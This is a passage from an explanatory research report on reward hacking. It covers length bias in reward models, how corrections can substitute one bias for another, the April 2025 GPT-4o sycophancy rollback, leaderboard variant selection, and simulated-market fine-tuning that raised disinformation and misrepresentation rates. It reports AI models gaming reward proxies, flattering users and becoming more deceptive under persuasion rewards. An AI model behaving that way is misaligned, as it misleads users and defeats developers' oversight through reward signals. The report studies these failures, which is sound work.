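An example with two unwanted features, length and confidence, shows how the fourth step can happen. The uncorrected reward is length + confidence + quality, each scaled to a standard deviation of one, and the correction removes the length term. If $\beta$ is 1 and the features are normally distributed, optimisation raises the average of each feature by its own coefficient in the reward, plus the coefficient of every other feature multiplied by that feature's correlation with the one being raised.

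Take a reference model whose longer answers hedge more (a correlation of −0.5 between length and confidence) and are somewhat better (a correlation of 0.3 between length and quality). Confidence and quality are uncorrelated. Before the correction, confidence rises by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and quality by 1 + 0.3 = 1.3. After it, both rise by 1. The correction has therefore added 0.5 to confidence and taken 0.3 from quality. Other correlations give other outcomes:

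| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Effect on confidence | Effect on quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Improvement with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

The correlations in the table are properties of the reference model's own answers. A benchmark made of other models' answers, such as RewardBench, RewardBench 2 or RM-Bench, gives no information about these correlations, even if it includes a perfect quality rating for every answer. Malik and colleagues found that reward models with high benchmark scores barely improved a policy from a different lineage. This result is consistent with the theorem, although it could have other causes.

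The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that outcomes can differ even when scores are identical, but not how often they do. The construction also relies on audit data from a source other than the reference model. A group that tests its correction on its own model's answers avoids this problem, though training may still lead the policy to produce answers that are rare or absent in the sample.

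A correction can also shrink the gaps between rewards, which accuracy on preference pairs doesn't measure. Halving every gap at $\beta=0.1$ has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling $\beta$ to 0.2. The policy then stays closer to the reference model, so it may pad its responses less simply because it has learned less.

### What evidence would be enough

The same paper also proves that a researcher can assign a correction to the right row of the table by comparing the answers of two policies trained from the same reference model, one on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. The comparison covers true quality and every unwanted feature other than the one targeted. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, because the outcomes are defined by changes in these measurements.

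The condition is hard to meet because true quality is unavailable for most chat prompts and nobody can list every unwanted feature in advance. Lamparth and colleagues accept that even a careful test can rule out substitution only among the features it measures. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, along with correctness and the spread of the rewards, on two or more reference models of different lineages.

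To keep the cost down, they allow best-of-n sampling in place of a full training run. A university group could afford that, but it is a milder test than training. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, best-of-n sampling added much less bold text than iterative DPO did, although the starting models differed. A bias that replaces length could likewise look negligible under best-of-n sampling and become serious in training.

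### Two published corrections tested again

Lamparth and colleagues applied this kind of test to the calibration curve and to Fein and colleagues' activation projection, using five reward models and best-of-n selection.

On AlpacaEval, calibration nearly eliminated the overall correlation between reward and length, but not the correlation among answers to the same prompt. Among those answers, all four newer reward models tended to score shorter ones higher after calibration, and for three of the models the correlation was larger in magnitude than before. On GSM8K, all five reward models tended to score longer solutions higher after calibration, and for the four newer ones the correlation was larger than before.

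Pooling prompts can produce this kind of error. For example, a simple question might have answers of 50 and 100 tokens, both with a reward of 1, and a complex question might have answers of 400 and 450 tokens, both with a reward of 3. Length makes no difference within either question, but a straight line fitted to all four points rises by 0.0056 per token. Subtracting that line removes nearly all of the reward difference between the questions, but it also creates a bias against length within each question, where the longer answer now scores 0.28 points lower than the shorter one. ODIN's batch-wide correlation can produce the same error.

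Calibration lowered the length-controlled win rate for two reward models and raised it for two others. In one case it also cut the accuracy of the selected GSM8K solutions by 3.6 points. Sampling noise does not explain the loss of quality in two combinations of reward model and benchmark. The researchers did not measure other biases in the selected answers, so they can't say whether these two losses are overcorrection or substitution. The projection did better, improving the selected answers for four of the five reward models.

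These results are compatible with the gains Huang and colleagues reported. Their DPO experiments used 2024 reward models with a strong preference for length, while four of the five models in the re-test had little of that preference left to remove. A correction that helps a strongly biased reward model can therefore harm one whose developers have already reduced the bias.

### The survey of 30 corrections

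Lamparth and colleagues also classified 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. Five of them, by Singhal, Park, Bu, Huang, Fein and their respective colleagues, show quality falling in at least one setting, though for Huang's and Fein's the fall appears only in the re-test. Twelve report that the trained or selected answers improved, but don't measure enough other biases to rule out a side effect. The remaining 13 don't measure the quality of a policy's answers. None of the 30 reports enough to show that a correction improved answers without side effects.

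The researchers judged other people's work by a standard they set themselves, and another group might draw some of the lines differently. They also applied it to their own work. Fein and Lamparth, who worked on the projection method, list it among the five with a failure. Most of the 30 works appeared before anyone had proposed the standard. Failing to meet it means that a work's success is unproven, which is a much weaker finding than that the work moved a bias elsewhere. Some works had partial evidence: Huang and colleagues tested their policies on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, and Chen and colleagues found no loss on four.

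None of the surveyed works measured how confident the policy sounded after calibration, so it is still unknown whether calibration makes a policy overconfident, as the fixed penalty did.

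## Whether proxy exploitation needs a commercial motive

Most of the researchers who studied length exploitation had no product to sell. None of the experiments described so far trained a policy to raise revenue or hold users' attention, yet many of the policies learned to write longer answers for a higher score. This suggests proxy exploitation doesn't need a commercial motive.

How far that inference goes depends on what the motive is supposed to explain. Someone who blames it could be making any of three claims:

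- Commercial metrics such as revenue and engagement are necessary for proxy exploitation, so a model trained without them would not exploit its reward.
- They are sufficient, so a model trained on them will exploit its reward.
- They make exploitation worse, even though it also happens without them.

One clear case of proxy exploitation without a commercial motive would show that the motive isn't necessary, and the academic experiments include several candidates. They don't test whether a commercial motive is sufficient, because none of them optimised a commercial metric. They also can't show whether commercial metrics make exploitation worse, since that requires comparing training with and without such metrics.

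The motive for training a model is also different from the metric used to train it. A company can train a model on maths problems to make money, and a university can train one on simulated sales out of scientific interest.

### Where the academic inputs come from

The counterexamples are only convincing if the experiments were reasonably free of commercial influence. Their main inputs were these:

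| Experiment | Who decided which answer was better | Base model | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues, WebGPT | Annotators working for OpenAI | Meta's Llama | OpenAI models |
| The same, Stack | Users of Stack Exchange, by voting | Meta's Llama | OpenAI models |
| The same, RLCD | Nobody: one reply came from a prompt asking for a worse answer (Anthropic supplied the user prompts) | Meta's Llama | OpenAI models |
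| Park and colleagues, dialogue | Crowdworkers working for Anthropic | Pythia, from the nonprofit EleutherAI | GPT-4 |
| Park and colleagues, summaries | Labellers working for OpenAI | Pythia | GPT-4 |
| Lu and colleagues, UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Tülu 2, which Ai2 built on Meta's Llama 2 | GPT-4 Turbo |

Every row has some connection to a company, and some of the funding also came from companies. Singhal and colleagues received gifts from Salesforce and Amazon. Dubois and colleagues had Open Philanthropy funding for the length-controlled AlpacaEval, but they also thank OpenAI and Together AI for free credits to run models.

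Data collected by a company doesn't necessarily reflect a commercial metric. OpenAI collected the WebGPT and summarisation labels before ChatGPT existed, from labellers who were comparing outputs for a research project. The labels don't include whether anyone came back the next day or paid for a subscription.

Commercial influence is harder to rule out for UltraFeedback. Its labels come from GPT-4, a commercial product, and OpenAI has published little about how it trained the model. GPT-4's bias toward long answers could come partly from what customers liked. If so, a policy trained on those labels would inherit a commercial preference that no one at the university had chosen.

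Stack is the best test of whether length bias depends on AI companies' labels, because its labels come from the votes of ordinary website users. The reward model's scores still rose with length, and PPO still lengthened the answers up to the token limit. Both results rely on token counts, so the commercial judge did not affect them. Meta's Llama had no preference training that could have introduced a bias toward length.

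Of the labels in the table, the upvote most resembles a product's feedback button. Stack Exchange is a commercial site, and votes measure what its readers approve of. But the voters were rating solutions to technical problems, and nobody had selected the answers to keep voters on the site.

Other experiments removed different company inputs. Park and colleagues used company labels but started from a nonprofit's base model, and answers still doubled in length. Chen and colleagues used ratings from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, and their ordinary reward model still favoured longer answers. None of these experiments removed every company input. But length bias appeared without company labels, without a company's base model and without any judge, so it probably doesn't depend on any one of them.

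The Fudan University survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* gives a general reason to expect this. It describes real quality as a function of many features $z$, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, and the evaluator as a compressed version of them:

$$r^*(x,y)=f(z;x,y)\qquad\qquad e(x,y)=C(z;x,y)$$

Here $r^*$ is the true quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $e$ is the score that training optimises, and $C$ is the compression. Because $C$ discards information, a good answer and a bad one can get the same score. Optimisation then favours whichever high-scoring answers are easiest to produce. The survey applies this argument to labels from humans and language models and to automatic checks of maths and code. It attributes the instability to the compression rather than to any particular source of reward.

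This is a plausible account of why some exploitation is likely under any developer, but it doesn't predict which feature a policy will exploit or how far. Two of the Qwen3 experiments described earlier used the same Skywork reward model, yet answers doubled in length in one and grew by about a tenth in the other. The developer also chooses what $C$ keeps or discards, so a motive could still matter.

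### What academics compete for

Researchers without a product still have things to gain, such as a published paper, a high place on a leaderboard or a method that other groups adopt. They need scores to make their case, and they can compute those scores often only if doing so is cheap. Dubois and colleagues point out that live human voting costs too much to guide model development, whereas AlpacaEval can be run after every change. They also call AlpacaEval a potential optimisation target for open models.

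A research group can end up favouring length without cheating. Suppose it trains ten versions of a policy with different settings and reports the one with the highest raw win rate. If the judge is biased towards long answers, the group will tend to pick a wordy version, even if nobody looked at length.

The leaderboard is poor evidence of how academics behave, because companies also release open models. Two companies, Snorkel and Contextual, made some of the open models that lost most from length control.

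Small annotation budgets matter too, because they make faults harder to detect. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from the development of Meta's character chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, in which three annotators judged each pair of replies. Training raised a reward model's accuracy from 59.0% to only 60.2% when measured against a single annotator's label, but from 66.8% to 71.0% on pairs where all three annotators agreed. A university group that can pay for only one label per pair could miss an improvement of four points, or a fault of the same size.

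Cost is also a likely reason that many of the corrections Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came without any measurement of the policy's quality. Scoring a reward model on a fixed benchmark is much cheaper than training a policy and having people read its answers.

Academic incentives can leave length bias in place, but publication also rewards researchers for exposing it. Singhal and colleagues became known in this area for showing that part of the improvement others had reported came from longer responses. They also released their code, reward models and policies so that others could check the work. A company has less to gain from disclosing that its latest improvement came mostly from longer responses.

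### User feedback and GPT-4o

The best-documented commercial case concerns flattery instead of length. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the new version agreed with users too readily. It validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. It attributes the flattery to too much attention to short-term feedback.

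A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

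This is close to what happened with length. Thumbs-ups, like preference labels, usually go to good answers, and the policy learned an easier way to earn them. Neither post says that revenue or time spent in the app was part of the reward. The signal OpenAI singles out is the kind of preference proxy a university could collect if it had the users.

Commercial motives may have played a larger part in the decision to launch. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It launched the model because the users who had tried it liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. A university group might also trust a good score over a few testers' misgivings, so even this decision doesn't isolate the effect of a commercial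 motive.

The evidence for the cause is much weaker than in the length experiments. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no comparison with a model trained without the thumbs ratings. Outsiders lack the data and reward models needed to make that comparison. Singhal and colleagues, by contrast, could replace the learned reward with length alone and see what changed.

### Picking the best of many models

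Companies can also exploit a proxy without training on it, by choosing which model to publish. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined this on Chatbot Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They collected random comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and identified 27 private models from Meta, tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories. According to the abstract of the later conference version, the provider with 27 variants then released one model publicly, which ranked second on the leaderboard.

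Choosing the highest-scoring of several model variants is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models instead of answers. Even if the variants are equally good, their scores differ by chance, so the highest score overstates that model's quality. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

The size of the advantage is in dispute. The paper mentions a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena replied that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain disappears as new votes come in. Arena added that the two identical copies differed by no more than the margin of error.

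The identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points, which corresponds to a standard error of about 10. By a rough calculation, the highest of 27 such scores would on average be about two standard errors, or 20 points, above the models' true level. This advantage shrinks as more votes reduce the standard error. Chance alone therefore gives some advantage at first, but much less than 100 points.

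Real variants differ, so a developer can find the one that voters truly like best. Arena's operators defended this in a statement quoted by The Decoder, calling it "a positive thing" to help models optimise for millions of people's preferences. That is right if votes measure quality, but Arena voters also tend to favour a very positive tone, and GPT-4o's test users liked a version that OpenAI had to withdraw.

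Singh and colleagues also argue that large companies get far more of the Arena's data. They estimate that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of it, 68 times the combined share of leading academic and nonprofit laboratories. To measure the effect of such data, they fine-tuned models on mixtures with different amounts of it. Raising the share from none to 70% increased the win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that Arena-Hard has no human voters, so the result doesn't show that the live ranking would move as much. The benchmark score still clearly rose much faster than general ability.

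Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes with the companies the paper criticises, and Arena was defending its own leaderboard. Arena says that any developer may test private models, that its policy has been public since March 2024, and that it had tested nine private models for Cohere. Academic laboratories may have had fewer versions to test. By September 2025 the site, then called LMArena, had promised in its leaderboard policy to keep a public log of changes to the ranking method.

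### An engagement target with short answers

Meta's character chatbots had an openly commercial target. Nie and colleagues set out to increase engagement breadth (how regularly people use the chatbots) and engagement depth (how much they use them when they do). Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after launch increased engagement, but average replies stayed between about 50 and 65 tokens over 15 versions. This suggests that a commercial metric is not sufficient for length exploitation.

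The developers worked to keep replies short. Annotators chose the more engaging of two replies, and the developers filtered the resulting pairs by differences in length and number of emojis. They also penalized long replies during reinforcement learning and tracked length after each stage of training. The product gave them a reason to correct length bias, since people read these chats on phones, where a block of text is unpleasant.

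The reward model trained on user traffic scored version 12 above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on user prompts. In the live test, however, engagement breadth hardly changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. The share of replies with emojis had also jumped. The researchers concluded that they had overfitted to the reward model, and afterwards tried to keep reward-model win rates below 65%.

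Engagement served here as an outside check, as a gold reward model does in academic experiments. It revealed a failure that the reward model had scored as a success. But it can't reveal replies that exploit engagement itself, for instance by keeping a lonely person talking for longer than is good for them. It is also a noisy measure of style, since version 11 raised engagement depth by 18.2% even though emojis had already spiked in that version.

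The cases differ in what the developers optimised, how many people it affected and how much outsiders can verify:

| Case | Proxy | Scale | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues | A reward model trained on preference pairs | 500 test prompts per dataset, no users | Data, code and models |
| GPT-4o | Several reward signals, including thumbs ratings | About 500 million weekly users | OpenAI's two accounts |
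| Private models on the Arena | Visitors' votes | 27 variants from Meta | Traces in the public comparisons, but not the private scores |
| Meta's character chatbots | Annotators' choices, checked against engagement | Millions of users | Meta's report, which gives engagement only as relative changes |

Commercial and academic proxies are fairly similar, since all of them depend largely on which answers people prefer. The two settings differ much more in scale and disclosure. A padded answer in a university experiment wastes a little compute when a judge model reads it, while a flattering answer from ChatGPT can reach someone in distress before anyone outside the company knows that the model has changed.

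### Training for simulated sales

Experiments that train models on commercial metrics can test whether those metrics make exploitation worse. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) ran such an experiment at Stanford with simulated markets. A model wrote competing sales pitches for a product, and 20 simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o mini, each picked the one they preferred. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the majority's choices. They did the same with campaign messages for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. In the version shown here, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages for problems.

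| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Llama 3.1 8B before | Llama 3.1 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging harm | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

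Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the instructions told the models to stay truthful. In a separate test, human participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions 56% of the time, so the training did make them more persuasive. El and Zou conclude that market pressure can systematically erode alignment. They also argue that most of the harm from deceptive content falls on the public, so the companies that profit from it have little reason to prevent it.

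The absolute changes are mostly small. In the first row, Qwen's misleading pitches rose from about nine to 13 across the 1,024 products in the test set. The largest relative increase was in Qwen's social media disinformation, but Llama's rate fell. Elections also aren't markets in the usual sense.

The main limitation in judging whether commerce makes matters worse is that El and Zou compared each trained model only with the same model before training. They did not train another copy on a non-commercial measure, such as which description readers found clearer. The rise in misleading claims might therefore come from optimising for any audience's approval, not just for sales. The researchers were also academics with nothing to sell, so the experiment shows that a commercial metric can do harm without a commercial motive.

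*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) supports the view that proxy exploitation does not need a commercial motive. The researchers rewarded models for changing people's beliefs, which need not involve selling anything, and misaligned behaviour rose substantially. They attribute this to a reward that favours whatever shifts beliefs most, whether or not the method is honest. In this setting, combining guidance on strategy, a better starting model and a reward that also covered alignment could improve both honesty and persuasiveness.

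### Would a nonprofit developer do better?

Proxy exploitation does not need a commercial motive. A public laboratory that used the same data, loss and random seed as a company would get the same padded answers. For example, DPO lengthened the answers of Tülu 2, a model from the nonprofit Ai2.

A nonprofit might, however, choose a different pipeline. El and Zou's economic argument supports this, although they recommend stronger governance and better incentives rather than public ownership. A developer with no engagement target loses nothing if shorter or less flattering answers reduce use of the model. If it also publishes its data and methods, others can find faults that it missed. Outside researchers were able to measure how much longer Tülu 2's answers had become because Ai2 had released the model. Ai2 adopted length-normalised DPO for its successor.

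A developer that is free to correct a bias may still correct it badly. Of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, Ai2's had the strongest bias against padded but correct maths solutions. Companies also don't always keep what users like. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, despite its good results in the A/B test, and promised to let behavioural problems block future launches. Companies have a strong incentive to fix faults that annoy their customers. A fault that customers enjoy for months would be a harder test, because correcting it would cost the company money.

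An experiment that varied the developer's motive would help, but none seems to have been published. A motive can only affect a model through people's choices about the method, so the experiment would have to leave some of those choices open. Researchers could give several teams the same base model, budget and pool of possible training data, and let each team choose its own rewards, corrections and stopping point. Some teams would earn a bonus for engagement and others for the accuracy and usefulness of their models' answers, as judged by experts. Researchers could then compare the finished models on length, flattery and factual errors to measure the motive's effect, and check the teams' records to see which choices produced it.
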